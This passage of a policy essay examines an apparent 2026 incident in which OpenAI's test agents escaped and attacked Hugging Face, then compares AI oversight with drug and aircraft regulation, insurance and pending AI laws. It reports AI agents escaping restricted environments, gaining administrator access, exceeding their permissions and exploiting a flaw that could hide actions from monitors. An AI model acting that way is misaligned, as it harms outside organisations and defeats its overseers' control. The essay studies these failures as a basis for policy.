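
This is evidence for both sides. A company that cared only about its reputation could have kept quiet and probably got away with it. But while OpenAI was gathering facts, the agency did not know about a weakness in its portal that somebody with worse intentions could have used.

OpenAI has not always been the first to reveal its own incidents. According to Mission Local, a Reuters investigation linked the company to agents that had taken over a German website in May, an incident OpenAI had not disclosed.

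### The pauses and the shelved release

OpenAI made its first big change to training in August. For two weeks it stopped reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards a model for completing tasks, on its latest models intended for release. It also delayed its largest planned reinforcement learning run. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (September 2026), that run started on 28 August, two days after the reports on the attack came out.

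The attack was only one of the reasons. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) explains that OpenAI also had early evidence that Astra, then its next big model, might reach the "Critical" level for hacking ability in the company's safety policy. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the company described the new measures as part of a broader tightening of standards as models improve. If that description is accurate, OpenAI acted partly because of an if-then commitment.

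Anthropic had a similar problem. Anadolu Agency reported in July that Anthropic's models had broken into three organisations during badly configured tests. In an August post, *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, Anthropic said it had halted outside evaluations of its models' hacking ability and paused some riskier training for several weeks.

In September, another OpenAI research model got limited internet access through a configuration error. OpenAI paused training of its most capable models again, this time for 11 days. Reuters reported later that month that the company had also shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which did not reliably stay within its permissions in internal tests.

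The September pause ended on 1 October, but OpenAI did not announce this until 23 October. During the pause, it had teams of agents try to escape its restricted environments. Some escaped through previously unknown flaws and reached the live internet. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes the company's claim that it found no route agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding from its monitors.

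Outsiders had less reason to be sure. On 22 October, METR and Redwood reported several weaknesses they had found in a pilot review earlier in the year, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), OpenAI told them it had fixed everything affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified this. OpenAI alone decided when to stop training and when it was safe to resume.

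The precautions were expensive. OpenAI estimates that running a model under its wider monitoring takes 20 percent more computing. In the autumn it was also spending more than $500,000 a day on reviewing old records for similar incidents. The review has led it to notify more than 100 organisations.

### What public bodies did

Congress responded mostly with letters. House members asked OpenAI to hand over its internal logs of the attack by 24 August, and OpenAI provided some a week late. On 9 September, Senator Josh Hawley opened an investigation with 16 questions to be answered by 1 October. CNA's *OpenAI faces Senate probe into Hugging Face incident* reports that he called it "reckless" to have continued testing after signs of trouble. Senator Chris Van Hollen wanted federal cybersecurity agencies to get immediate access to information about the risks of OpenAI's models. Scripps News' *Senators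 from both parties question OpenAI on breach of AI startup* reports that OpenAI's spokesperson answered both senators by pointing to the report the company had already published. Mother Jones saw the Senate investigation as a mild concession to public opposition and doubted it would lead to serious regulation.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which can sue companies for unfair or deceptive practices, has more power to get answers. In mid-October it sent OpenAI and Anthropic each a subpoena (a legally binding demand for documents) more than 50 pages long, and reportedly plans to make their executives testify under oath. California's attorney general also opened an investigation into the attack. Australia set up a task force and is considering a law that would make companies report such incidents.

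All this came after the harm, and none of these bodies had detected the attacks. One state body, the UK's AI Security Institute, did catch agents misbehaving in a test of its own, when some of the OpenAI models it was evaluating went beyond the test's limits. According to OpenAI, the institute noticed unusual data transfers on 28 July and contained the activity within about an hour. The response was fast, but the incident also means that moving dangerous tests from companies to governments would not remove the danger of escape.

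### Why a company may take too little care

The attack is a simple example of an externality, because OpenAI ran the test and Hugging Face bore part of the cost. OpenAI could easily pay for damage on that scale. The argument for regulation is stronger when the possible damage exceeds the value of everything the company owns.

To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a precaution costs $200 million and cuts the chance of a $5 trillion disaster by 0.01 percentage points, or one in 10,000. Suppose also that the company is worth $500 billion and cannot lose more than that.

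- Value to society: $5 trillion × 0.0001 = $500 million.
- Value to the company: $500 billion × 0.0001 = $50 million.

Society would gain a net $300 million from the precaution, but the company would lose $150 million. A company that considers only its own finances will skip it, even if it understands the risk perfectly.

Making the company liable for the damage does not solve this. The News International's *OpenAI, Anthropic subpoenaed by FTC over AI safety incidents and consumer harms* reports that the FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, has suggested that developers should pay for harm from hacks that result from their tests. This would work well for an attack like the one on Hugging Face. But in the $5 trillion disaster, the company already loses everything, so a court cannot take more. The company would need to have $2 trillion at stake before the precaution paid for itself.

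The state could instead require the precaution in advance. A fine or a loss of customers would also lead the company to take it, as in the race between two developers, if the company expected to lose more than $150 million by skipping it.

The weak point is the 0.01, which nobody knows how to measure. If the precaution cuts the risk by less than 0.004 percentage points, it is worth less than $200 million to society, and a law that requires it wastes money. If it cuts the risk by more than 0.04 percentage points, the company has enough reason to take it without a law. A law helps only if the reduction is between those two figures. The upper figure is ten times the lower one because the harm is ten times what the company can lose, so the range in which regulation helps grows with the size of the disaster.

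This calculation does not explain OpenAI's conduct before the attack very well. The agents also got administrator access to one of OpenAI's own research clusters, so the company had selfish reasons to watch them more closely. It already had the monitors but did not use them, which looks more like disorganisation than a decision to save money at others' expense. An outside inspector might have noticed that the monitors were not in use, but the threat of a fine might have made little difference to people who did not know they had a problem.

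### Do the pauses show that self-governance works?

OpenAI and Anthropic stopped valuable work that they could legally have continued, while competing with each other and with Google. They also published embarrassing details. This is evidence against the claim that companies never put safety ahead of speed.

Critics reply that the companies acted only after outsiders were hurt, and the record from May to July supports them. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several signs that OpenAI missed or did not act on. OpenAI decided to stop the tests more than seven weeks after the first one appeared. It could have investigated when the agents crashed its service, but it repaired the service and carried on.

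The criticism fits less well from September on. OpenAI paused for a second time after an escape that it said it had contained, and it held back GPT-6.1 Astra before any customer could use it. Both are decisions one would want from a careful developer. But by then senators and journalists were asking questions, and another public failure would have badly damaged the company. Nobody outside OpenAI can tell how much of its caution came from what it had learned and how much from fear of what governments might do. If fear played a large part, the state deserves some of the credit for the pauses, much as INPO's peer pressure worked better after the nuclear regulator had shut a plant.

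The pauses were also short, at two weeks in August and 11 days in September. A leading AI company can tolerate pauses of that length, so they are even weaker evidence about a long pause than Anthropic's six-week delay.

The case for a legal duty to notify victims is much stronger than the case for putting the state in charge of these tests. Such a duty would not require officials to measure how dangerous a model is, and it would not have stopped OpenAI from running any of its tests. Services Australia would have learned about the hole in its portal weeks earlier. OpenAI now says it would welcome mandatory reporting in Australia, and The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* describes its request for stricter rules in California.

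## Drug licensing after thalidomide and the Boeing 737 MAX

People who want pre-deployment approval for AI, and not just a duty to report harm afterwards, usually cite medicines and aircraft, as *Certified Safe* (2024) does. Under its plan, a regulator would authorise the training of each large model, agree safety requirements with the developer during training, and allow release only after experiments showed that the model met them.

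The two precedents support different conclusions about government control. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) kept the disastrous drug thalidomide off the American market in the 1960s. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) left most of the checking of the Boeing 737 MAX to the manufacturer and approved the airliner in 2017. Two of the planes later crashed within five months of each other.

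### How the FDA kept thalidomide out

American drug licensing grew out of a failure of self-governance. In 1937 the S.E. Massengill company began selling a liquid version of a common antibacterial drug. Its laboratory had checked the flavour, appearance and smell, but nobody had tested whether the liquid was poisonous. It contained diethylene glycol, a poison found in antifreeze, and killed more than 100 people. A 1938 law made companies show the FDA that a new drug was safe before they sold it. If the FDA did not object within 60 days, the company could start selling the drug.

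The West German company Chemie Grünenthal started selling thalidomide in 1957 as an unusually safe sedative, and pregnant women in many countries took it for nausea. In September 1960 an American company, Merrell, applied to sell it in the United States. Frances Kelsey, a medical officer who had joined the FDA a few weeks earlier, thought the safety evidence was poor. Whenever the FDA's 60-day review period was about to end, she told Merrell that its application was incomplete, which restarted it. Early in 1961 she read in a British medical journal that some long-term users had nerve damage, and she asked Merrell for evidence that the drug would not harm a fetus. Merrell had none. It complained to her superiors, who backed her.

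In November 1961 a German doctor linked thalidomide to a rise in babies born with missing or shortened limbs, and Grünenthal withdrew it. By the usual estimate, the drug harmed about 10,000 babies worldwide, about 40 percent of whom died around the time of birth. *Certified Safe* counts 17 affected births in the United States.

Some of those 17 mothers got the drug because Merrell had given tablets to more than 1,000 American doctors for what it called clinical trials, which needed no approval. An approval law for AI could have the same gap. The agents that attacked Hugging Face escaped from a test, which a rule about releases would not have covered. This is one reason to make developers get permission before training as well as before release.

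The comparison between countries is good evidence for requiring government approval of drugs, because thalidomide was the same everywhere. But Canada also required companies to submit new drugs to the government, and its officials let thalidomide through. Canadian pharmacies sold it until March 1962, more than three months after the German withdrawal. Kelsey didn't know about the limb defects when she held up the application, and a less stubborn reviewer might have given in.

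In October 1962 Congress passed the Kefauver-Harris amendments, which gave the FDA 180 days to decide on a drug application and made companies prove in clinical trials that a drug worked. The effectiveness requirement had little to do with thalidomide, which did work as a sedative and had been blocked by the FDA under the old law. Critics also blame this requirement for most of the delay that followed.

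### Drug lag

The economist Sam Peltzman published the classic criticism of the amendments in 1973. American companies had introduced about 40 new drugs a year in the decade before the amendments, but only about 16 a year from 1963 to 1970. Peltzman blamed the law for the drop and found little evidence that it had kept many useless drugs from patients. He estimated that consumers lost about as much as they would from a 5 to 10 percent tax on their prescriptions.

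His conclusion depends on how many drugs companies would have introduced without the law. The number of new drugs had started falling before 1962, and companies in other countries were also finding new drugs harder to discover. In 1978 Henry Grabowski, John Vernon and Lacy Glenn Thomas compared the United States with Britain and found that during the 1960s the number of new drugs per dollar of research fell about sixfold in the United States and about threefold in Britain. This suggests that American regulation caused only part of the fall.

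Drugs that did reach Americans often reached them late. William Wardell, a clinical pharmacologist, called this the "drug lag" in the early 1970s, after comparing the United States with Britain. Beta blockers, which can prevent deaths after a heart attack, are the best-known example, and critics think earlier American approval would have saved thousands of lives. But practolol, a beta blocker that Britain approved early and the FDA never approved, damaged some patients' eyes so badly that its maker withdrew the tablets in the mid-1970s.

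The lag later shrank. From 1992 drug companies paid fees that let the FDA hire more reviewers, and the agency accepted review deadlines in return. By the 2000s it was usually faster than its European counterpart. Tomas Philipson and colleagues estimated in 2008 that the faster reviews had saved between 140,000 and 310,000 years of life, while drugs approved in this period that later left the market for safety reasons had caused the loss of at most 56,000. Daniel Carpenter and colleagues found in the same year that drugs approved just before a deadline had more safety problems afterwards, though the FDA disputed some of their data.

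Some people, including supporters of a ban on advanced AI research, believe that the FDA still kills more people than it saves. If Anyone Builds It's *Can a technology really be stopped?* says the agency kills "far more people" by slowing down life-saving drugs than it saves by blocking dangerous ones, but gives no figures. These supporters see no contradiction, because they expect superintelligent AI to kill everyone and would accept almost any delay to avoid that.

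The claim about the FDA has a plausible mechanism. An official who approves a drug as harmful as thalidomide will face a congressional hearing, but one who delays a good drug for a year will rarely hear from the families of people who died waiting. Even honest, competent officials therefore have a reason to be too cautious.

However, calculations of deaths from delay usually start with drugs that turned out to work. Most drugs that enter human trials fail, and nobody knows in advance which ones will succeed. If companies could sell drugs without trials, many would run fewer trials, and doctors would have to guess which drugs work. The estimates also tend to leave out the dangerous drugs that companies never submit because they expect a refusal. The evidence from the 1990s supports a faster agency with more staff, but it doesn't show whether patients would be better off with no agency.

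### When is a review worth the delay?

The same trade-off applies to an AI model. Suppose a public body takes three months to review a model that would otherwise bring society $1 billion in benefits a month, and the harm the review is meant to prevent would cost $1 trillion.

- Cost of waiting: 3 × $1 billion = $3 billion.
- Break-even reduction in risk: $3 billion ÷ $1 trillion = 0.003, or 0.3 percentage points.

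The review is worth it if it cuts the chance of the harm by more than 0.3 percentage points, for example from 0.5 percent to less than 0.2 percent. A one-month review would have to cut it by only 0.1 points. The required reduction depends heavily on the other two numbers, as this table for a three-month review shows.

| Benefit forgone per month | Harm of $100 billion | Harm of $1 trillion | Harm of $10 trillion |
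|---|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | 3 points | 0.3 points | 0.03 points |
| $10 billion | 30 points | 3 points | 0.3 points |

A legislature can set only one of these numbers, the length of the review. Economists could roughly estimate the monthly benefit the new model would add, based on how earlier models have been used. Nobody knows how large the harm would be or how much a review would reduce the chance of it.

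The reduction in risk is especially hard to estimate because it depends on how dangerous the model is and how good the review is. If a review stops only one in four of the models that would cause a disaster, the initial risk must be at least 1.2 percent for the review to cut it by 0.3 percentage points. The review also reduces risk much less if a foreign developer releases a similar model in the meantime.

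Drug regulators can measure some of this. A trial of 3,000 patients has a 95 percent chance of turning up at least one case of a side effect that strikes one patient in 1,000. No equivalent trial exists for a catastrophe that has never happened, and *Certified Safe* lists the lack of reliable experiments as one of the main obstacles to its own plan. People who are sure that a three-month review is worthwhile, or that it is wasteful, are mostly guessing at the 0.3.

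### How Boeing came to check its own aircraft

On 29 October 2018 a Boeing 737 MAX crashed into the sea off Indonesia, and on 10 March 2019 another crashed in Ethiopia. The crashes killed all 346 people on board. Both involved MCAS, software that Boeing had added because the MAX's larger engines made the aircraft less stable in some conditions. MCAS could push the nose down without a command from the pilots, and it relied on a single sensor that measured the angle of the wing to the oncoming air. Both times, the sensor gave false readings and MCAS pushed the nose down repeatedly until the pilots lost control.

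The FAA approved the MAX, but Boeing's employees did most of the certification work. For more than 50 years, the agency has let qualified staff at manufacturers check some of their own company's designs on its behalf, because they know the product and the FAA has few engineers. It intended this for familiar or low-risk parts. According to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), the FAA had delegated 28 of the MAX's 87 certification tasks to Boeing in 2013, and 79 of 91 by November 2016. About 45 FAA employees, 24 of them engineers, oversaw some 1,500 Boeing employees acting on the agency's behalf.

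These representatives worked for the FAA in theory, but Boeing paid and supervised them. In a 2016 company survey, 39 percent of those who answered said they had felt "undue pressure". Boeing also had financial reasons to avoid awkward questions. It was racing to match a new Airbus, and it had promised Southwest Airlines, which had ordered 200 MAXs, a discount of at least $1 million per aircraft if the FAA required pilots to train for the MAX in a simulator.

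The committee found that important facts stayed inside the company:

- In 2012 a Boeing test pilot took more than 10 seconds to respond to MCAS in a simulator, and called the result "catastrophic". FAA guidance assumed four seconds. At least four representatives knew about the test, but the committee found no evidence that any of them told the FAA.
- In 2013 Boeing staff planned to describe MCAS as an addition to an existing system, because calling it new might bring more certification work and training. A representative agreed to the plan.
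- In March 2016 Boeing made MCAS more powerful at low speeds. Hours later it asked the FAA to let it remove MCAS from the pilots' manual. The officials who agreed did not know about the change.

Some representatives did raise the right concerns. In 2015 one asked whether a single faulty sensor could set off MCAS, and in 2016 another asked how pilots would cope if it kept activating. Their warnings did not get beyond their colleagues, and neither did those of the OpenAI team that noticed trouble in May 2026.

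### Capture, or too few engineers?

The committee attributed the FAA's weak oversight to regulatory capture. Its best evidence is that FAA managers sometimes overruled their own specialists in Boeing's favour, including over the MAX's rudder cables and another Boeing airliner's lightning protection. In an internal FAA survey, 56 percent of employees in the aircraft certification service thought outside influence on the agency was affecting safety.

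Democratic staff wrote the report, and the committee's Republicans called it "partisan", as Airline Weekly's *737 MAX Accidents 'Horrific Culmination' of Boeing, FAA Missteps, House Says* notes. But the figures on delegation and staffing came from the transport department's inspector general and an international panel of aviation regulators. A separate committee appointed by the transport secretary defended delegation in principle and wanted to improve it.

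Capture explains only part of the failure. Even honest officials would have struggled to supervise 1,500 people with a staff of 45, and the FAA offices that dealt with different parts of the MAX communicated badly. This matters for AI because more engineers would help an overstretched agency but might do little for one whose managers ignore the engineers they have.

The FAA's response to the first crash is harder to excuse. In December 2018 its analysts estimated that, without a fix, the MAX fleet could have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime. The agency let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on the software. It did not ground them until three days after the second crash, when China, the European Union and Canada had already done so. Having several independent regulators helped here, and defenders of self-governance make a similar argument for having several independent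 companies.

### The reform of 2020

Congress had encouraged the delegation. A law signed in October 2018, less than four weeks before the first crash, required the FAA to "delegate fully" the functions it had agreed to hand over (US Code, as reproduced by CustomsMobile). Congress removed that wording in the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act of December 2020.

Under the new law, the FAA approves each company representative itself and can remove them. It may not delegate work on safety-critical features such as flight controls until it has checked the assumptions about how pilots will react, according to a summary from the Office of Senator Cantwell. The Congressional Research Service's *Legislative Reforms to Commercial Aircraft Certification* explains that the law also bans undue pressure on representatives. AVweb's *Congress Passes "Aircraft Certification, Safety, and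 Accountability Act"* adds that manufacturers must have formal systems for managing safety.

The law still allowed the FAA to delegate less critical work, with FAA advisers to keep in touch with the representatives (Travel Weekly, *Pilots praise beefed-up FAA aircraft certification*). The reform did not fix Boeing's factories. In January 2024 a panel blew out of a MAX in flight because workers had not refitted the bolts that held it. Nobody died. The FAA limited how many MAX aircraft Boeing could build. In September 2025 it restored part of Boeing's authority to issue final safety certificates for individual MAX aircraft, which it had taken away in 2019.

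### Aviation's longer record

Two crashes are a poor basis for judging a system that covers millions of flights. Arnold Barnett and Jan Reig Torra of MIT estimated in 2024 that the worldwide risk of dying on a commercial flight was one in 350,000 boardings in 1968 to 1977 and one in 13.7 million in 2018 to 2022. The later period includes both MAX crashes, and flying was still about 39 times safer. In the United States, airlines had one passenger death from 2010 to 2018, with more than 10 million flights a year. A collision between an airliner and an army helicopter over Washington in January 2025 killed 67 people, but it had nothing to do with the certification of a new design.

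Flying also became safer for reasons other than regulation. Engines and navigation improved, investigators published the causes of accidents, and airlines know that passengers avoid carriers that crash. Still, given aviation's record, it is hard to argue that requiring approval before use must stifle an industry or fail to protect anyone. The record also supports some delegation, since the FAA delegated part of the approval work throughout these decades. The MAX disaster came after the agency had delegated far more of that work, including parts it had at first kept.

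AI regulators would have much less to learn from than aviation regulators do. A crashed aircraft leaves wreckage and a flight recorder, and the cause usually becomes clear before many more crash. Aircraft designs also last for decades, which gives inspectors time to use what they learn.

### Who should choose an AI evaluator?

Outside evaluators are more independent than Boeing's representatives, because they are not the developer's employees. But they may still depend on the developer for money, access and future contracts.

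Whether a company pays its reviewer matters less than whether it can choose the reviewer. Drug companies pay a large share of the FDA's costs for reviewing medicines, but a company that dislikes its reviewer can't take its application to a competing US agency. An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat supports the distinction. Factories there normally chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan (2013) gave some factories randomly assigned auditors, paid those auditors from a common fund, and sent a second team to repeat some of the measurements. These auditors were 80 percent less likely to report falsely that a factory met the pollution limit, and the factories cut their pollution.

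This experiment is the best evidence for Anthropic's suggestion that government agencies assign good evaluators at random, but it changed several things at once, so random assignment may not explain most of the result. The second team could also check the first team's work by measuring the same chimney. Lenient AI evaluators would be much harder to catch, because two competent evaluators may honestly disagree about whether a model is dangerous.

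The MAX also suggests that evaluators need a duty to pass on anything that seriously affects safety, even if no rule specifically requires it. No rule required Boeing or its representatives to share the 10-second test. METR and Redwood Research faced a different limit when they agreed to leave OpenAI's safeguards out of their first report on the Hugging Face attack. A regulator could prevent such gaps by setting the scope of an evaluation itself. It should also require a new evaluation after a major change, since the FAA officials who approved the MAX manual had in mind a weaker version of MCAS than the one Boeing installed.

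### Licensed private regulators

The government could combine private expertise with public authority by licensing private regulators. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes letting developers choose to join one of several such regulators, which would certify that the developer met a high standard of care. In return, people harmed by a customer's misuse of a model could not sue the developer for it. The government would oversee the regulators, which could compete on cost and technical standards. They could also pass safety information between developers, who might break antitrust law if they shared it directly.

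This would probably be faster than an ordinary agency, and a mistake by one regulator would not bind the whole industry. But the developer would choose its own regulator and could pick a lenient one, as it could with evaluators. Ball includes safeguards against a race to the bottom, which would have to be strong.

Shipping has long used a similar system. Many governments let private classification societies inspect ships, and the shipowner usually chooses and pays the society. In December 1999 the *Erika*, a tanker that one of these societies had certified, broke up off Brittany and polluted a long stretch of coast. European governments responded with stricter supervision, and port inspectors now publish figures on how often they find ships certified by each society to be unsafe. AI officials could not score private regulators this way, because they hope to prevent all the disasters that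 would show which regulator was careless.

The reward for joining, a shield from lawsuits, is also a weak point. It is worth less to a company that could cause far more damage than it can pay for, so such a company has less reason to join. The shield would leave some victims without compensation. It also would not apply to an attack like the one on Hugging Face, which came from the developer's own test rather than from misuse by a customer.

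### Regulation through insurance

An insurer has a better reason to be strict, because it loses money if it is too lenient. It can charge careless companies more, inspect them, and refuse to cover them unless they adopt precautions. But insurance also creates moral hazard, meaning people take less care when someone else will pay for the damage. Trout (2025) argues in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* that insurance reduces harm only when the insurer's efforts outweigh this effect. Trout works for a company that underwrites AI risks, but the company did not fund the article.

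Insurers have sometimes paid for safety research and enforced strict codes. They have also charged too little in order to win customers, and encouraged companies to comply superficially with safety rules or hide information from courts. Trout expects insurers to do the most good where accidents are catastrophic and harm people other than the insured company's customers, because those customers are less likely to punish the company for such accidents. Frontier AI fits that description, but he doubts that the right kind of insurance will appear by itself. He would require developers to buy cover for catastrophes, preferably from one specialised insurer or a mutual owned jointly by the developers. He would not let a developer meet the requirement through an insurer it alone owns.

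A mutual insurer would give AI developers a financial stake in one another's safety, which nuclear utilities already have. The same inspectors would also examine several companies. With only one insurer, a developer could not shop around for a lenient one. But the developers might use their control of the mutual to keep its standards low.

The larger difficulty is that no insurer could pay for a $1 trillion disaster. Suppose a policy pays at most $50 billion. A review that cuts the chance of disaster by 0.3 percentage points is worth $3 billion to society but saves the insurer only $150 million (0.003 × $50 billion). So the insurer would not demand a three-month delay that cost the developer $3 billion. It might well demand cheaper precautions, such as switching on monitors the developer already has.

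Insurance therefore suits harms that are large but still payable, and even for those the insurer must set a price without a history of claims. If the law required insurance, a frontier developer that no insurer would cover could not operate. That would give private insurers considerable power, and the public would want to know who supervised them.

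## AI laws in force and bills before Congress: who may stop a model

The AI laws passed so far rely more on disclosure than on insurance or approval. The European Union and China can also keep a model off their markets, while the frontier AI laws of California, New York and Illinois let the developer decide whether to release it. Several bills in Congress would give the federal government a role in that decision.

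### The European Union's AI Act

The AI Act puts its heaviest duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", and presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations poses such risk. Developers must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching that figure. They must also test the model, reduce the risks, guard against theft and report serious incidents, but they don't need permission to release the model. These duties took effect in August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later.

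It can now do the following:

1. Demand documents and information from the developer.
2. Evaluate the model itself or appoint experts to do so, with access to the source code if necessary.
3. Tell the developer to correct a breach of the rules, or to reduce a serious risk that the evaluation has found.
4. Tell the developer to restrict the model, withdraw it from the market or recall it.

If the developer refuses, the Commission can fine it up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual sales or €15 million, whichever is higher, so a company with sales of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million. The Commission has had these powers for only four months, which is too short a time to judge how willing it is to use them. An order to withdraw a model would apply only in Europe, and no regulator can recall a model whose weights people have already downloaded.

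In March 2023 Italy's data protection authority used EU privacy rules adopted years before ChatGPT existed to order OpenAI to stop processing Italians' personal data. OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy for about four weeks, until it had added privacy notices and a check on users' ages.

### China's filing system

China comes closest to pre-deployment approval. Since August 2023, a company that wants to offer the public a generative AI service capable of influencing public opinion has had to assess the service's safety and file it with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. Although this is called filing, officials test the service and can refuse it. By the end of March 2025, 346 services had completed the process.

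The tests are mostly about content. A 2024 technical standard lists 31 risks, beginning with violations of "core socialist values" and including discrimination and theft of trade secrets. The rules do not cover models that a company uses only internally. Officials do enforce them against services that skip the process. In 2024, for example, local regulators in Chongqing made small companies suspend AI writing and chat services for this reason.

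Opponents of licensing can cite China to show that an approval system can serve censorship. But censorship is a stated aim of the Chinese rules, so they are weak evidence that a law about biological weapons would be extended to political opinions.

### California, New York and Illinois

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework, follow it, describe each new frontier model and report serious incidents. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation. The law does not let any official block a release.

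New York's RAISE Act, as the legislature passed it in June 2025, would have gone further than California's law by prohibiting the release of a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after legislators agreed to drop the prohibition and replace most of the text with language close to California's. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027. It gives developers 72 hours to report an incident, compared with California's 15 days, and allows fines of up to $3 million for repeated violations.

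Illinois legislators passed SB 315, the newest of the three, shortly before two members of Congress released a first draft of federal rules in June 2026 (Future of Privacy Forum, *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, 2026).

The attack on Hugging Face was the first prominent test of California's law. The attorney general's investigation may still find that OpenAI broke a rule other than the duty to report.

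### Five federal proposals

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the *FRONTIER Act* (2026) in July. It would create a federal version of the state disclosure laws and let the Secretary of Commerce suspend a model in an emergency. Trahan has been rewriting it since. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that her new version would expand incident reporting and require audits of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build their successors with little human involvement. Obernolte had not signed on to the new version.

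The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), also from the House, would require large developers to maintain the technical ability to shut down their systems. The Department of Homeland Security could order a shutdown after a serious incident. Supporters quoted in *Reps. Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill*, from Rep. Ted Lieu's office, say no law now guarantees that companies can shut down their systems.

The trade news site MeriTalk reports that the American AI Security Act, introduced in November, would require the National Security Agency (NSA) to review covered models before release.

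Anthropic has drafted its own bill and shown it to legislators. The News' *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* describes a plan requiring the Commerce Department to persuade a federal judge before anyone could suspend a model.

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar want to ban superintelligence outright and pause advanced AI development until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence has written safety rules. The Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency* reprints their summary of the bill.

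| Proposal | Trigger | Who decides | Time limits | Highest penalty | Effect on state law |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, July | Imminent risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage | Secretary of Commerce | 45 days, then renewable orders of 90 days | $10 million a day; 10 years in prison | Displaces state rules on disclosure, audits and incident reports for catastrophic risk |
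| FRONTIER Act, November revision | No bill text yet | No bill text yet | No bill text yet | No bill text yet | Displaces only weaker state rules |
| AI Kill Switch Act | An incident outside testing, such as 10 deaths, $100 million in damage or loss of control | Secretary of Homeland Security | Orders have no expiry date | $20 million a day | None |
| American AI Security Act | Release of a covered model, or a major change to one | NSA, under Commerce Department rules | 30 days, plus up to 30 more | Not reported | Not reported |
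| Anthropic's draft | Imminent threat of more than 50 deaths or severe injuries, or over $1 billion in damage | Federal judge in Washington, at the Commerce Department's request | Evaluators report a threat within 72 hours | Not reported | Displaces some rules on disclosure, evaluation and incident reports |
| Superintelligence ban | Building superintelligence, or advanced AI during the pause | New Department of Artificial Intelligence | Permanent ban; pause lasts until rules exist | Dissolution of the company; 20 years in prison | Not reported |

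### An official first, or a judge first?

Under the FRONTIER Act, an emergency order would work as follows:

1. The Secretary of Commerce makes a preliminary determination and issues a provisional order, which lasts up to 45 days. The developer gets a chance to fix the problem first, unless the danger is too urgent.
2. The developer has 10 days to ask for a hearing, and the Secretary must decide within 30 days of the request.
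3. The Secretary may then issue a final order for 90 days and renew it on the basis of fresh findings.
4. The developer can challenge a final order in the federal district court in Washington.

Until there is a final order, courts may review the provisional order only on constitutional grounds. The provisional order could therefore stop a model for 45 days without a judge examining the evidence. The Secretary has to justify the order at the hearing, but also chooses the hearing officer. The Secretary must consult the Under Secretary for AI Security, a post the bill creates, but doesn't have to follow the advice.

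Anthropic's draft involves a judge from the start of the process. This could cause delay, but federal judges can grant temporary restraining orders within a day or so in other kinds of cases. A judge would struggle with the technical evidence, but so would a Secretary of Commerce, and both would depend on experts. The extra check therefore seems worth a short delay.

The AI Kill Switch Act gives the official the most freedom. A company has 48 hours to ask Homeland Security to reconsider an order, which stays in force in the meantime. If the department doesn't answer within five days, the request counts as refused. The company can challenge the order in a federal appeals court, but the order has no expiry date. Sponsors of a later version could easily add one.

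The American AI Security Act guards against official delay differently. MeriTalk reports that a developer may release its model if the government misses its deadline of at most 60 days. American drug law worked in almost the same way when Frances Kelsey held up thalidomide, so a review with such a deadline can protect the public if the reviewer is stubborn enough. But an NSA with too few AI specialists might miss the deadline.

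A review before release also cannot find every problem. Daniel Ho of Stanford, quoted in Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*, calls such testing important but "not enough" and wants harm reported after release too.

### The verifiers in the FRONTIER Act

Emergency orders under the FRONTIER Act would be rare. The Act would affect the largest developers more through verifiers, private organisations that the Commerce Department licenses. A company that has earned over $5 billion and spent at least $10 billion on AI in three years would have to hire one. The verifier would see unredacted records and report at least every six months.

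This design avoids some of the faults in the approval of the Boeing 737 MAX. The verifier sends each report to the government and the company at the same time, so the company can't withhold bad findings. A verifier loses its licence if a model it has verified turns out to lack adequate protection, unless it had warned of the problem and the company ignored the warning. But the company still chooses its verifier, and the bill shields verifiers from almost all lawsuits.

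The verifier must also judge whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the size and probability of each. This is the right comparison in principle, but the probability of disaster is unknown, so the verifier would have to certify a guess. Nobody could complete the calculation for the three-month review in the previous section for the same reason.

### The Hugging Face attack under each text

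The table shows what each law or proposal would probably have required or allowed when OpenAI's agents escaped from their test in July.

| Law or proposal | Would OpenAI have had to report the attack? | Could the state have stopped the test? |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Arguable | Probably not |
| Chinese filing rules | No | No |
| California's SB 53 | No, according to state officials | No |
| FRONTIER Act | Yes, within 72 hours | Only by finding an imminent catastrophe |
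| AI Kill Switch Act | Probably not | Probably not |
| American AI Security Act | Probably not | No, because it reviews releases |
| Anthropic's draft | Not reported | Only if a judge found an imminent catastrophe |
| Superintelligence ban | Not reported | Probably, through the pause on development |

New York and Illinois use California's definition of a serious incident, so their laws would probably give the same answer. The answer under EU law is uncertain because the AI Act exempts research and testing before a model reaches the market, but developers of the riskiest models are also expected to manage the models' risks during development.

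The FRONTIER Act improves on California's law by making "loss of control" of a model a reportable incident even if no one is hurt. It makes no exception for tests. The company must report within 72 hours of learning enough to reasonably believe that an incident has happened.

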